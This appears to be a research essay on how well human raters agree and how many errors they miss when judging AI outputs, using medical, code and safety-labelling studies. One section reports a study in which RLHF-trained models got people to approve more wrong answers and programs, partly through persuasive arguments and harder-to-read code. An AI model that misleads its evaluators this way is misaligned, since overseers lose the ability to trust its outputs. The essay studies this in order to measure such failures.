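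Asking raters a yes/no question does not ensure high agreement. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for training models to be safe, crowdworkers labelled responses as safe or unsafe and also ranked them. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers, cites 81.68% agreement on the safety label, which corresponds to a kappa of at most about 0.63. At first, the crowdworkers did both tasks in one step and disagreed so much about harmlessness that a large portion of the rankings was unusable. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15% after the researchers abandoned this procedure. Over two months, it rose from 60–70% to around 90%. The crowdworkers probably needed time to learn what the researchers meant by "safe", because the label covers cases such as a refusal to answer a harmful question, which counts as safe.

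Simplifying a rating scale doesn't always raise agreement either. *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026) asked people to score replies to hateful and misleading posts. Raters agreed most about how well a reply corrected factual inaccuracies, but kappa was only 0.348. When the researchers merged the higher scores into one category and the lower scores into another, agreement rose on nearly every quality except factual correction.

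Raters should agree more easily about short answers, which give them fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose every claim in an answer is true, but each rater has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging any given claim. Two raters would agree 98% of the time about an answer with one claim. If the answer had 30 claims, each rater would wrongly flag at least one 26% of the time, and they would agree only 61% of the time about whether the answer was free of errors. The difference between trivia answers and summaries fits this explanation, although those studies also differed in what raters had to mark.

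A reference answer is most useful when it settles the question, as it did for trivia raters, who could check whether a response contained an accepted answer and then stop. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of raters had a reference answer worth 5 points and a detailed scoring guide. They could use the reference answer to spot a wrong response, but they still had to decide how many points to give a response that took a different approach. They gave the same score only 52.2% of the time, and their scores differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time. Agreement was highest for the lowest score and declined steadily towards the highest. This may partly reflect how often raters used each score, but it also fits the idea that a bad answer is easier to recognise than a very good one.

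Telling raters which error to check for has the most direct support, because McAleese and colleagues' contractors read the same critiques to answer both the question about the described bug and the broader questions. But someone must already know about an error to ask raters about it. OpenAI knew about these bugs because it had paid people to insert them, and contractors who reviewed the code without a description of the bugs missed many of them.

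## Why agreement on flagged errors does not show that errors are found

When raters only check errors that someone has already found, high agreement is not evidence about the errors that everyone missed. This is a selection problem, because the study includes only errors that somebody was able to notice.

For example, ten raters might all agree that an answer about a sprained ankle gives too high a dose of ibuprofen. The same answer might also fail to warn that ibuprofen can be dangerous for people who take blood thinners. If none of the raters noticed the missing warning, their agreement would still be perfect.

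Letting raters search for errors themselves doesn't solve the problem, because two raters who miss the same error still count as agreeing.

### High agreement with half the errors missed

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 outputs contain a serious error. Two raters search all of them independently. Each has a 30% chance of finding any given error, and neither raises false alarms. On average, their results will look like this:

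| | Outputs with an error | Outputs without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 4.5 | 0 |
| Only the first rater flags | 10.5 | 0 |
| Only the second rater flags | 10.5 | 0 |
| Neither rater flags | 24.5 | 950 |

The raters agree on 979 outputs, or 97.9%, yet 49% of the errors go undetected by both. They agree far more often by both missing an error (24.5 outputs) than by both finding one (4.5 outputs).

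Kappa is a better warning here. Each rater flags 1.5% of outputs, so chance agreement is about 97.0% and kappa is 0.29. In general, if a share $\pi$ of outputs contain an error and each rater independently finds a share $r$ of the errors,

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - 2\pi r(1-r) \qquad \kappa = \frac{r(1-\pi)}{1-\pi r}$$

With errors in 5% of outputs, the formulas give:

| Recall of each rater | Percent agreement | Kappa | Errors that both raters miss |
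|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.1% | 0.10 | 81% |
| 30% | 97.9% | 0.29 | 49% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 0.49 | 25% |
| 70% | 97.9% | 0.69 | 9% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 0.90 | 1% |

Percent agreement is the same for raters who find 30% of errors and raters who find 70%. It falls as recall rises from 10% to 50%, because the raters find more errors but often different ones.

Kappa is close to recall in this table only because the raters' misses are independent. Suppose instead that 15 of the 50 errors are obvious to both raters and neither notices the other 35. Each rater still finds only 30% of the errors, but they now agree on every output, so kappa is 1.

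### Estimating missed errors from the overlap

Capture-recapture uses the number of errors two raters both found to estimate how many they both missed. Ecologists use the method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many animals in a second catch have marks. With raters, the errors the first rater found correspond to the marked animals. If the second rater found 30% of those errors, a natural guess is that the second rater found 30% of all the errors.

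If the raters find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

In the example with independent raters, this is 15 × 15 / 4.5 = 50, which is correct. The raters found 25.5 different errors between them, so by this estimate they missed 24.5. In practice, an estimate from so few shared errors would be very rough. An overlap of three errors would give a total of 75, and an overlap of six would give 37.5.

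A larger sample would reduce this random variation, but raters would still tend to miss the same errors. Suppose 20 of the 50 errors are conspicuous and 30 are subtle, and each rater finds 60% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the subtle ones.

| | Conspicuous errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Found by each rater | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Found by both raters | 7.2 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
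| Missed by both raters | 3.2 | 24.3 | 27.5 |

Each rater still finds 15 errors, but more of these are the same errors because both raters find mostly conspicuous ones. The estimated total is now 15 × 15 / 7.5 = 30. The raters found 22.5 different errors between them, so the method estimates that they missed 7.5, when they missed 27.5. Kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.49, even though neither rater has improved and together they miss more errors.

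If the raters have the same chance as each other of finding any given error, but some errors are harder than others, the estimate is about

$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{1 + c^2}$$

Here $N$ is the true total and $c$ is the standard deviation of the chances of finding each error, divided by the average chance. In this example, $c^2$ is 0.67, so the method finds only 60% of the true total.

Other problems can make the estimate too low or too high. It will be too low if two raters flag the same output for different errors and the researchers count this as a match. It will be too high if one rater concentrates on facts and the other on reasoning, because they will find few of the same errors. A false alarm from one rater also raises it. But when raters have similar training and methods, there is a serious risk that they miss the same errors, so the estimate is better treated as a minimum.

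### Bugs planted in code

Researchers can measure recall more directly by planting errors, because they know what raters should find. In the CriticGPT project, McAleese and colleagues had contractors critique code with inserted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the bugs than the contractors did.

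The bugs were designed to be hard to find. The people who inserted them had to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, although this rule was not strictly enforced. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse than the models mainly because they made fewer comments. The contractors also sometimes didn't know a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were difficult to spot.

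CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had already rated "flawless". Most of this data was unrelated to code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

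On its own, the 6% could make the "flawless" ratings look nearly always right. However, the difference between 6% and 24% is an imperfect measure of how many errors the second contractors missed. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, and a convincing critique may have led some contractors to mark an answer down unfairly.

CriticGPT was much less useful when contractors had to identify the correct solution to a hard programming problem. For each competition programming problem, McAleese and colleagues sampled ChatGPT solutions until they had one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and giving them one AI critique of each solution did not help significantly.

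McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because it had one attempt to find a bug in a solution that had taken many attempts to produce. They used an early critic from the GPT-4 family, so the result is a poor guide to how much a current model would help. It does show that a critic that helps with one set of bugs may not help with another.

### Errors in medical papers

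Medical journals tested recall, the share of existing errors that reviewers find, long before AI developers did. In an early experiment, the *BMJ* inserted eight weaknesses into a paper it was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two weaknesses. None commented on more than five, and 16% did not mention any.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, analysed a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major errors inserted. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. If every error were equally hard to find and reviewers worked independently, it would take seven reviewers who each found 30% of the errors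 to find 90% of them together.

Short training courses made little difference in this trial. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training reviewers may slightly improve error detection.

These trials may underestimate what reviewers noticed, because reviewers argue for or against publishing a paper and don't necessarily list all its faults. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may stop there. But in Schroter and colleagues' trial, reviewers who rejected the papers reported more errors than those who did not, so stopping early can't be the main reason for the low totals.

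Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 readers, half of them medical students, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published paper with natural errors. They told readers that a discrepancy meant two or more statements that cannot all be true. For example, the paper reported that 18.1% of 200 patients had a condition, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the total. Readers who recorded their time spent a median of 20 minutes.

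On average, readers found only 4.7% of the 39 discrepancies, and 62% found none. Even readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5%. Many readers said they had looked at the paper's conclusions or compared its treatment groups instead of searching for discrepancies.

Some discrepancies were much easier to find than others, which makes capture-recapture underestimate the total. About 47 readers found the easiest one, whereas about 12 would have found each of the 39 if all had been equally hard to find. Nobody noticed that the paper implied a patient had a negative score on a heart failure scale that has no negative values. The total of 39 may also be too low, because Cole and colleagues knew of 37 discrepancies after long study of the paper, and the readers found two more.

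Once the researchers showed them the discrepancies, readers recognised much more easily that something was wrong. Of the 154 who said what should happen next, only 10 would have let the paper stand. Not everyone answered, and agreeing that a paper needs attention is easier than confirming each discrepancy. Still, readers could miss nearly all the errors in a paper and then, once shown them, largely agree that they called for a response.

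### When raters make the same mistakes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people approved a model's wrong answers before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. People had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the passage, and ten minutes to judge each program, during which they could write tests and run it.

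The models barely improved at either task after training, but people approved their wrong outputs more often. Wen and colleagues trained two models on the questions, one with a task-specific reward model and the other with a general reward model based on people's preferences between chat responses. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two simple tests.

| Training | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
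|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming task, raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If the raters had made independent mistakes, only the program's correctness would have linked their verdicts, and the correlation between raters would have been about 0.49² = 0.24. The actual correlation is much higher, so raters must often have been wrong about the same programs.

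Raters probably missed errors because of how they checked the programs. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, such as very large numbers. A program that fails only on such inputs will pass every rater's tests. After training, the models also wrote programs that were harder to read, so raters relied more on those tests.

It is less certain whether ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task scored answers without seeing the passage. The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage, which was not enough to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. It could therefore earn more reward by sounding convincing, but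 it had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did this only for questions with the general reward model and did not repeat the part with human raters. Their criticism makes the increases in the table doubtful as evidence about normal training, but it doesn't explain why people approved so many wrong outputs before training.

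The time limits may explain much of that. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far more than most people can read in three minutes. Even before RLHF, people misjudged the answers at least 40% of the time, not much better than chance. They would presumably do better with more time, but many of the crowdworkers and members of the public who compare chat responses spend no more than three minutes.

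### More recent tests and help from AI

People still overlook errors inserted into text from newer models. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write pairs of long factual answers, then inserted factual errors into one of each pair. Three non-expert raters compared the answers. They called a tie 18% of the time. When they chose an answer, they preferred the one without the inserted errors 76.83% of the time.

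Counting ties, raters chose the better answer in about 63% of judgments and the worse one in about 19%. If raters who noticed the errors always chose the better answer, and the rest called a tie or chose at random, then raters noticed the errors only about 44% of the time (63% − 19%). This estimate is rough because some raters may have noticed an error and still preferred the answer that contained it. Automated judges that could check facts with a web search chose the better answer about 80% of the time.

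Automated judges can also reveal mistakes in labels that several people agreed on. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined four datasets in which people had labelled whether one text was factually consistent with another. Where language models' labels differed from the originals, two experts re-examined the example without seeing either label. They found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of the examples in each dataset, including two datasets whose labels were the majority vote of three trained raters.

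Some of the wrong labels were false alarms, so these percentages don't measure missed errors alone. The true rates may also be higher, because the experts did not recheck examples where the models' labels matched the original label. They would have missed any mistake that people and models both made.

Raters who use AI to find errors may find more of them but become more alike in what they miss. In a study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did. They often deleted the model's comments, but added their own less often.

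Suppose two raters use the same AI critic on the 50 errors in the earlier example. The critic finds 30 of them, both raters accept all 30, and each independently finds 30% of the other 20. Each rater's recall rises from 30% to 72%, and kappa rises to 0.88. But the capture-recapture estimate of missed errors would now be less than one, when the raters had actually missed almost ten. To estimate what an AI-assisted team misses, researchers need an unassisted rater, a different critic or planted errors.

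### Whether these tests are too pessimistic

People can reliably detect some kinds of error even when their average recall is poor. Experts in the ReaLMistake project almost always recognised carefully defined errors, and raters for the Remote Labor Index easily rejected corrupt files and videos that were far too short. Even in Schroter and colleagues' trial, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers reported the biased randomisation, the most frequently detected error.

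Inserted errors may also be harder to find than natural ones. In the CriticGPT project, inserted bugs were harder to catch than bugs that people had detected in ordinary ChatGPT answers. If most natural bugs are like the detected ones, a test with inserted bugs will underestimate how many bugs raters catch in practice.

This comparison has the same selection problem. McAleese and colleagues point out that the natural bugs were easier to find partly because someone had already caught them. Nobody knows how hard the undetected ones were to find. Cole and colleagues' readers missed nearly all the natural discrepancies in a published paper, so natural errors can also be hard to find. But that paper was unusual because the researchers chose it for its many discrepancies, and some readers may have overlooked an impossible percentage because it seemed unimportant.

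Recall on planted errors is best understood as recall on errors of that kind, and it may be higher or lower for the errors that a particular AI system makes.

### What a study of error detection should report

To show that raters reliably find errors, researchers need a count of the errors in the outputs that doesn't depend on those raters. They can plant errors, or have someone check a random sample much more thoroughly than the raters did. If the count comes from other people who read the same outputs in the same way, it will leave out errors that everyone tends to miss.

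The thorough check has to include outputs that nobody flagged, because checking only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not missed errors. In the example with independent raters, about 2.5% of the unflagged outputs contain an error. A perfect check of 100 of them would find no errors about 8% of the time, so researchers would need a sample of several hundred to estimate the rate of missed errors with much confidence.

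Studies should report recall separately for different kinds of error and levels of severity. If raters find 95% of 90 formatting errors and 20% of 10 dangerous errors, their overall recall is 87.5%, even though they miss eight of the ten dangerous errors. The number of errors also matters. Someone who finds all of 20 planted errors could have a true recall of 86%, because a person with that recall would find all 20 about 5% of the time.

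Recall also means little without the false alarm rate, since a rater who flags every output will find every error. The results should include how long raters had, what tools they could use, and whether they knew errors were present. Readers in Cole and colleagues' study knew to look for discrepancies, and people reading an output for ordinary purposes would probably notice fewer.

If several raters search the same outputs, publishing each rater's findings is more useful than publishing an agreement score alone. Other researchers can then calculate how many new errors each additional rater found, use capture-recapture to estimate how many errors every rater missed, and see which kinds of error only one rater found.

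## Physicians rating AI medical answers for harm and for quality

The evidence is mixed on whether physicians agree more about which AI answers are dangerous than about which are good, partly because "harm" covers several different judgments. We would expect more agreement about danger if people agree more about errors than about overall quality. Physicians also share years of training and have strong reasons to care whether advice could injure someone.

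### Four questions about one answer

A physician could ask four questions about the answer on treating a sprained ankle:

1. Is any statement in it false?
2. Could it injure a patient?
3. How severe would the injury be?
4. How good is the answer overall?

An answer about ibuprofen that gives the wrong year for its invention is false but harmless, while one that omits the warning about blood thinners could injure someone even if everything it says is true. The severity of harm also depends on the patient, since the same dose might give one person an upset stomach and another a bleeding ulcer. Overall quality includes accuracy and potential harm, as well as clarity, tone and usefulness.

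Physicians can often settle the first question by looking something up. The second and third require them to predict what a reader will do and guess at that reader's health, and the AI's answer may give no information about either.

### Whether an answer is correct

Physicians agree fairly well about correctness when they have a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge five language models' answers to each of 200 questions. The questions came from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. The physicians saw the flashcard's own answer and marked each model's answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. They had not practised together or discussed any cases. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1%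 of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.612.

Raw agreement was highest, at 89.1%, for Gemma 3 4B, a weak model that was right only 13.6% of the time. Kappa for its answers was 0.618, almost the same as the average, so the physicians agreed more often because its failures were more predictable, not because they were better at judging its answers.

The physicians also rated how difficult each question was, this time without a reference. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.208 for difficulty and 0.598 for correctness.

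Philipp and colleagues compared each physician's rating with the majority rating of the other nine and found 88.3% agreement. Agreement would have been about 91% if every answer had been equally hard to judge, and about 84% if the physicians had all agreed on some answers and guessed at random on the rest. The actual figure lies between the two, so the disagreement probably includes both individual slips and answers that divided the group.

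This is good evidence that physicians agree about correctness, but it provides little evidence about whether they agree about harm. "Incorrect" covered answers that were false, incomplete, too vague or potentially unsafe, so two physicians could agree on the label for different reasons. The agreement figures also exclude abstentions, which were more common on harder questions.

In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026), three maternal health experts scored a chatbot's answers to 59 real questions from pregnant women in India, using a scale from 1 (best) to 3. Not every expert scored every answer. The experts agreed more on correctness (weighted kappa 0.45) than on how well the answer suited the local context (0.37) or on communication, which included readability and tone (0.14).

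The gap between the kappas of 0.45 for correctness and 0.14 for communication probably overstates the difference in agreement. An expert's score was within half a point of the others' average 78% of the time for correctness and 72% for communication. If nearly all the communication scores were similar, kappa could be low even though the experts rarely differed by much. Each pair of experts also had only 18 to 39 answers in common, and kappa for correctness ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 across pairs.

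Two of the 59 answers had serious problems with correctness. One treated slow fetal growth as potentially normal without stressing that a clinician should check it. The other gave reassurance that depended on the stage of pregnancy, which the user had not mentioned. The experts did not consider either answer a safety concern, so they were judging correctness and harm separately.

The experts also scored the worst plausible harm from following each answer. The average was 1.24, close to the best possible score, and no answer had a serious safety problem. The chatbot answered likely emergencies with prewritten messages, which Jha and colleagues excluded from this exercise, so the experts had few dangerous answers to agree or disagree on.

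### Whether an answer meets a stated criterion

HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, judges replies to health questions by many specific criteria instead of a single rating of overall quality. Physicians wrote the criteria, which describe what a reply should include or avoid and are each worth between −10 and 10 points. The benchmark also has 34 "consensus criteria" that apply to many conversations, each used for a conversation only if several physicians agreed that it was suitable. Physicians then marked whether models' replies met these criteria.

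*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. In 94.1% of cases, exactly two physicians judged the same reply against the same criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Physicians agreed in more than three quarters of cases and marked criteria as met 77.0% of the time. Two physicians choosing at random in that proportion would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so kappa is about 0.36. Some of this agreement arises because most replies meet certain criteria and few meet others. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 15.8% of the variance in verdicts to which criterion the physicians were judging. Without that share, kappa would be roughly 0.25, so physicians agreed only weakly about which replies met a given criterion.

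Physicians' disagreement rates across the seven themes ranged from 19.2% for hedging (whether a reply expressed the right amount of uncertainty) to 30.0% for context seeking (whether it asked for missing information). Emergency referrals, the theme most directly related to harm, had the second-highest rate, 25.8%. These rates aren't corrected for how often replies met the criteria in each theme, so emergency referrals may not have been harder to agree on than other themes. But the rates provide no evidence that physicians agree more when a patient's safety is at stake.

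HealthBench also reports agreement between physicians as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes, and random verdicts would score about 0.5.

Missing information seems to matter more than uncertainty in medicine itself. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some of the requests by kind of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the request | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
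|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only uncertainty that more information could not resolve | 13.4% |
| Some uncertainty that more information could resolve | 28.0% |

Two physicians who don't know whether a treatment works may still agree that a reply should say this is uncertain. If a request leaves out the patient's age or symptoms, they may each imagine a different patient and rate the same reply differently. This fits the earlier argument about requests with more than one reading, but nobody tested it by adding the missing facts to the same requests and checking whether agreement rose. The criteria used for incomplete requests may also have been harder to apply.

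Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict physicians were in general accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. They attribute another 81.8% to the individual case and interpret it as noise in physicians' judgments. That figure overstates the noise because their model has no term for the reply itself, so it includes real differences between replies that both physicians recognised. A kappa of 0.36 implies that disagreement still makes up most of the variance, about 64%.

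### Whether a clinical action would cause harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked physicians about harm more directly. For each of 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, the researchers listed actions the doctor could take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. A panel of 29 physicians gave 12,747 ratings, three for each of 4,249 actions. The physicians used a single scale to rate both whether an action's benefits outweighed its harms and how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be.

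Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance on appropriate and inappropriate actions, counting ratings as concordant if the highest and lowest were no more than two points apart. On the standard nine-point version of their scale, three people choosing at random would meet this test about 19% of the time, so the physicians agreed far more often than chance would produce.

But the physicians may have agreed much less about severity. On the standard scale, scores of 1 to 3 all mean that an action is inappropriate, so three raters who chose at random among those scores would always count as concordant. Physicians can therefore be concordant on whether to do something even if they disagree about how badly the wrong choice would harm a patient.

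The 95.5% figure also excludes actions that were neither clearly appropriate nor clearly inappropriate. If the researchers used the same ratings to decide which actions were clear, they removed many disputed actions before measuring agreement, as happened in HelpSteer2-Preference.

The models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the severe errors were failures to recommend something. A physician who only looked for false statements would miss most of these errors. A rater with the list of actions can check the answer against it instead of having to work out what is missing.

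### Psychiatrists rating mental-health answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that experts agree more about harm. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, eating disorders and ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 answers.

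Three psychiatrists with four to thirteen years of clinical experience scored all 360 answers on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written each answer. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together. Each scale ran from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with a written description of every level. A 5 meant no foreseeable harm on one of the two harm scales, and no chance that a user would act on harmful content on the other.

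| Quality | Reliability of one rater (ICC) | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
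| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

The pooled ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variance in scores came from differences between answers. Both harm scales were less reliable than most of the quality scales. Some of these differences are too small to be certain, but harm was clearly not rated more reliably than quality. The psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood had a correlation of 0.914, so they barely distinguished the two.

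Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most where the stakes were highest. They measured how far the three scores for an answer typically fell from their average. This deviation was 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for those about ADHD. The difference was statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The deviation was slightly larger for answers about hallucinations, at 0.602, although the paper's abstract gives suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topic. These figures are averages across all eight qualities, so they don't show that the psychiatrists disagreed specifically about the harm in suicide-related answers.

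In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different approaches. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that avoided active harm. Rater B worried that a safe but cold answer might make a user close the chat and not try again. Rater C paid most attention to the user's culture and circumstances, information an AI system usually lacks.

The scores for boundaries show how these approaches could lead to disagreement. Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of the answers, and to 96% of those that Rater A gave a 4. Rater C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

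Jafari and colleagues consider this a conflict of values that no change to the scale could resolve. I think the scale caused some of the disagreement. It defines a 2 as an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 needs a clear statement of the AI's role. An answer that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and recommends professional help fits neither description. Asking about the disclaimer and overstepping separately might have produced much more agreement, though the psychiatrists could still have disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters.

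The harm scores fit the account of clinical approaches less well. Jafari and colleagues read Rater C's high scores as a sign that this rater saw the most harm, in keeping with strict scores elsewhere, but on the written scale high scores mean less harm. The raters had these descriptions on screen as they worked, so of the three, Rater C probably found the answers the least harmful and also the least helpful. It is reasonable to hold both views, but they don't amount to general strictness.

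The interviews took place after the scoring, so some of the explanations may be rationalisations, like those in *Aligning to Illusions*. The psychiatrists scored each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have given an answer the same score again.

### How much a narrow range of answers could explain

Average harm scores ranged from 3.94 to 4.78 out of 5, so most of the answers seem to have been fairly safe. This restriction of range could have made reliability low even if the psychiatrists would easily have recognised a dangerous answer.

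A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. For severity of harm, the three scores for an answer differed from their mean by an average of 0.48 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the variance between raters judging the same answer is about 0.54. With an ICC of 0.186, the variance between answers would be about 0.12.

Now replace 36 of the 360 answers with advice so dangerous that all three psychiatrists give it a 1. The variance between answers rises to about 1.11, and the average variance between raters falls to about 0.48. The ICC becomes

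$$\frac{1.11}{1.11 + 0.48} \approx 0.70$$

Reliability would have gone from poor to good even if the psychiatrists had judged the other 324 answers exactly as before. The low ICCs for harm are therefore weak evidence that psychiatrists can't agree about dangerous advice, and better evidence that they can't rank mostly safe answers by how harmful they might be.

A narrow range of scores doesn't explain the 1.69-point gap between two raters' average scores for boundaries. It also doesn't explain why scores were further apart for suicide-related answers than for ADHD answers, because that comparison uses distances in points, not a ratio like the ICC. However, the ADHD scores may have been closer because more of those answers were so clearly harmless that everyone gave them a 5.

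Doctors disagreed in similar ways long before AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on atypia, a borderline category between normal tissue and cancer. Pathologists who read the same atypia slides twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Some of the disagreement about borderline cases therefore probably reflects each pathologist's own inconsistency, and the same could be true of the psychiatrists.

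Psychiatry may also be a field where it is unusually hard for raters to agree. Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." In field trials of the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, clinicians' agreement on major depression had a kappa of 0.28, even though they had met the patients. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance.

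### Shared knowledge and different approaches to risk

Physicians agree most clearly on whether a short answer matches accepted medical knowledge and on whether a doctor should take a clearly appropriate or inappropriate action. They probably also recognise extremely dangerous advice, although few of these studies included enough of it to tell. They agree less on whether an answer should have sent someone to hospital, how prominent a disclaimer should be, and how much harm a mostly safe answer might cause.

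Physicians can disagree about a referral even when they agree on every medical fact. Let $p$ be the chance that a patient has an emergency, $m$ the cost of missing it and $c$ the cost of an unnecessary visit. Sending the patient to hospital is worthwhile when $pm$ is greater than $(1-p)c$, or in other words when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

Suppose a user describes chest pain, and two physicians agree that the chance of a heart attack is 3%. One considers a missed heart attack 99 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and so would refer anyone with a risk above 1%. The other considers it 19 times as bad and would refer anyone above 5%. If an AI answer tells the user to wait, only the first physician will mark it as harmful.

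Jha and colleagues had to balance missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals when designing their maternal health chatbot. They describe missed emergencies as the greater danger, but point out that unnecessary referrals cause anxiety and burden hospitals. They found the right balance hard to quantify and often reached agreement only through discussion.

Different thresholds for acceptable risk would help explain why HealthBench's physicians disagreed more than average about emergency referrals, but these studies don't show how much of the disagreement those thresholds cause. The physicians might also have imagined patients with different levels of risk. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask each physician to estimate the chance of an emergency and the severity of the outcome before judging the answer. If the estimates match but the verdicts differ, the physicians disagree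 about how much risk is acceptable. If the estimates differ, more information about the patient might be enough for the physicians to agree.

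## Software reviewers on defects and on design quality

In code review, a programmer reads a change to a piece of software and decides whether to merge it into the shared code. The reviewer considers whether the change works, whether it is secure and whether other people will be able to maintain it. Automated tests can partly check whether it works by running the code on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. But code that passes may still fail on other inputs or be vulnerable to an attack nobody thought to test. Tests are even less useful for judging whether the next programmer will understand the code.

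### One bug and two correct versions

Suppose someone asks for a Python function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to `n`, and receives this:

```python
def add_up_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total += i
    return total
```

In Python, `range(1, n)` stops at `n - 1`, so `add_up_to(3)` returns 3 instead of 6, which is called an off-by-one error. A reviewer who only reads the code could miss it, but anyone who sees that result will agree that the function is wrong.

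Here are two ways to fix it:

```python
def add_up_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total += i
    return total
```

```python
def add_up_to(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

Both versions give the right answer for every whole number from 0 upwards, so more tests of these inputs won't show which is better. One reviewer may prefer the loop because any programmer can see what it does, while another may prefer the formula because it is shorter and stays fast when `n` is large.

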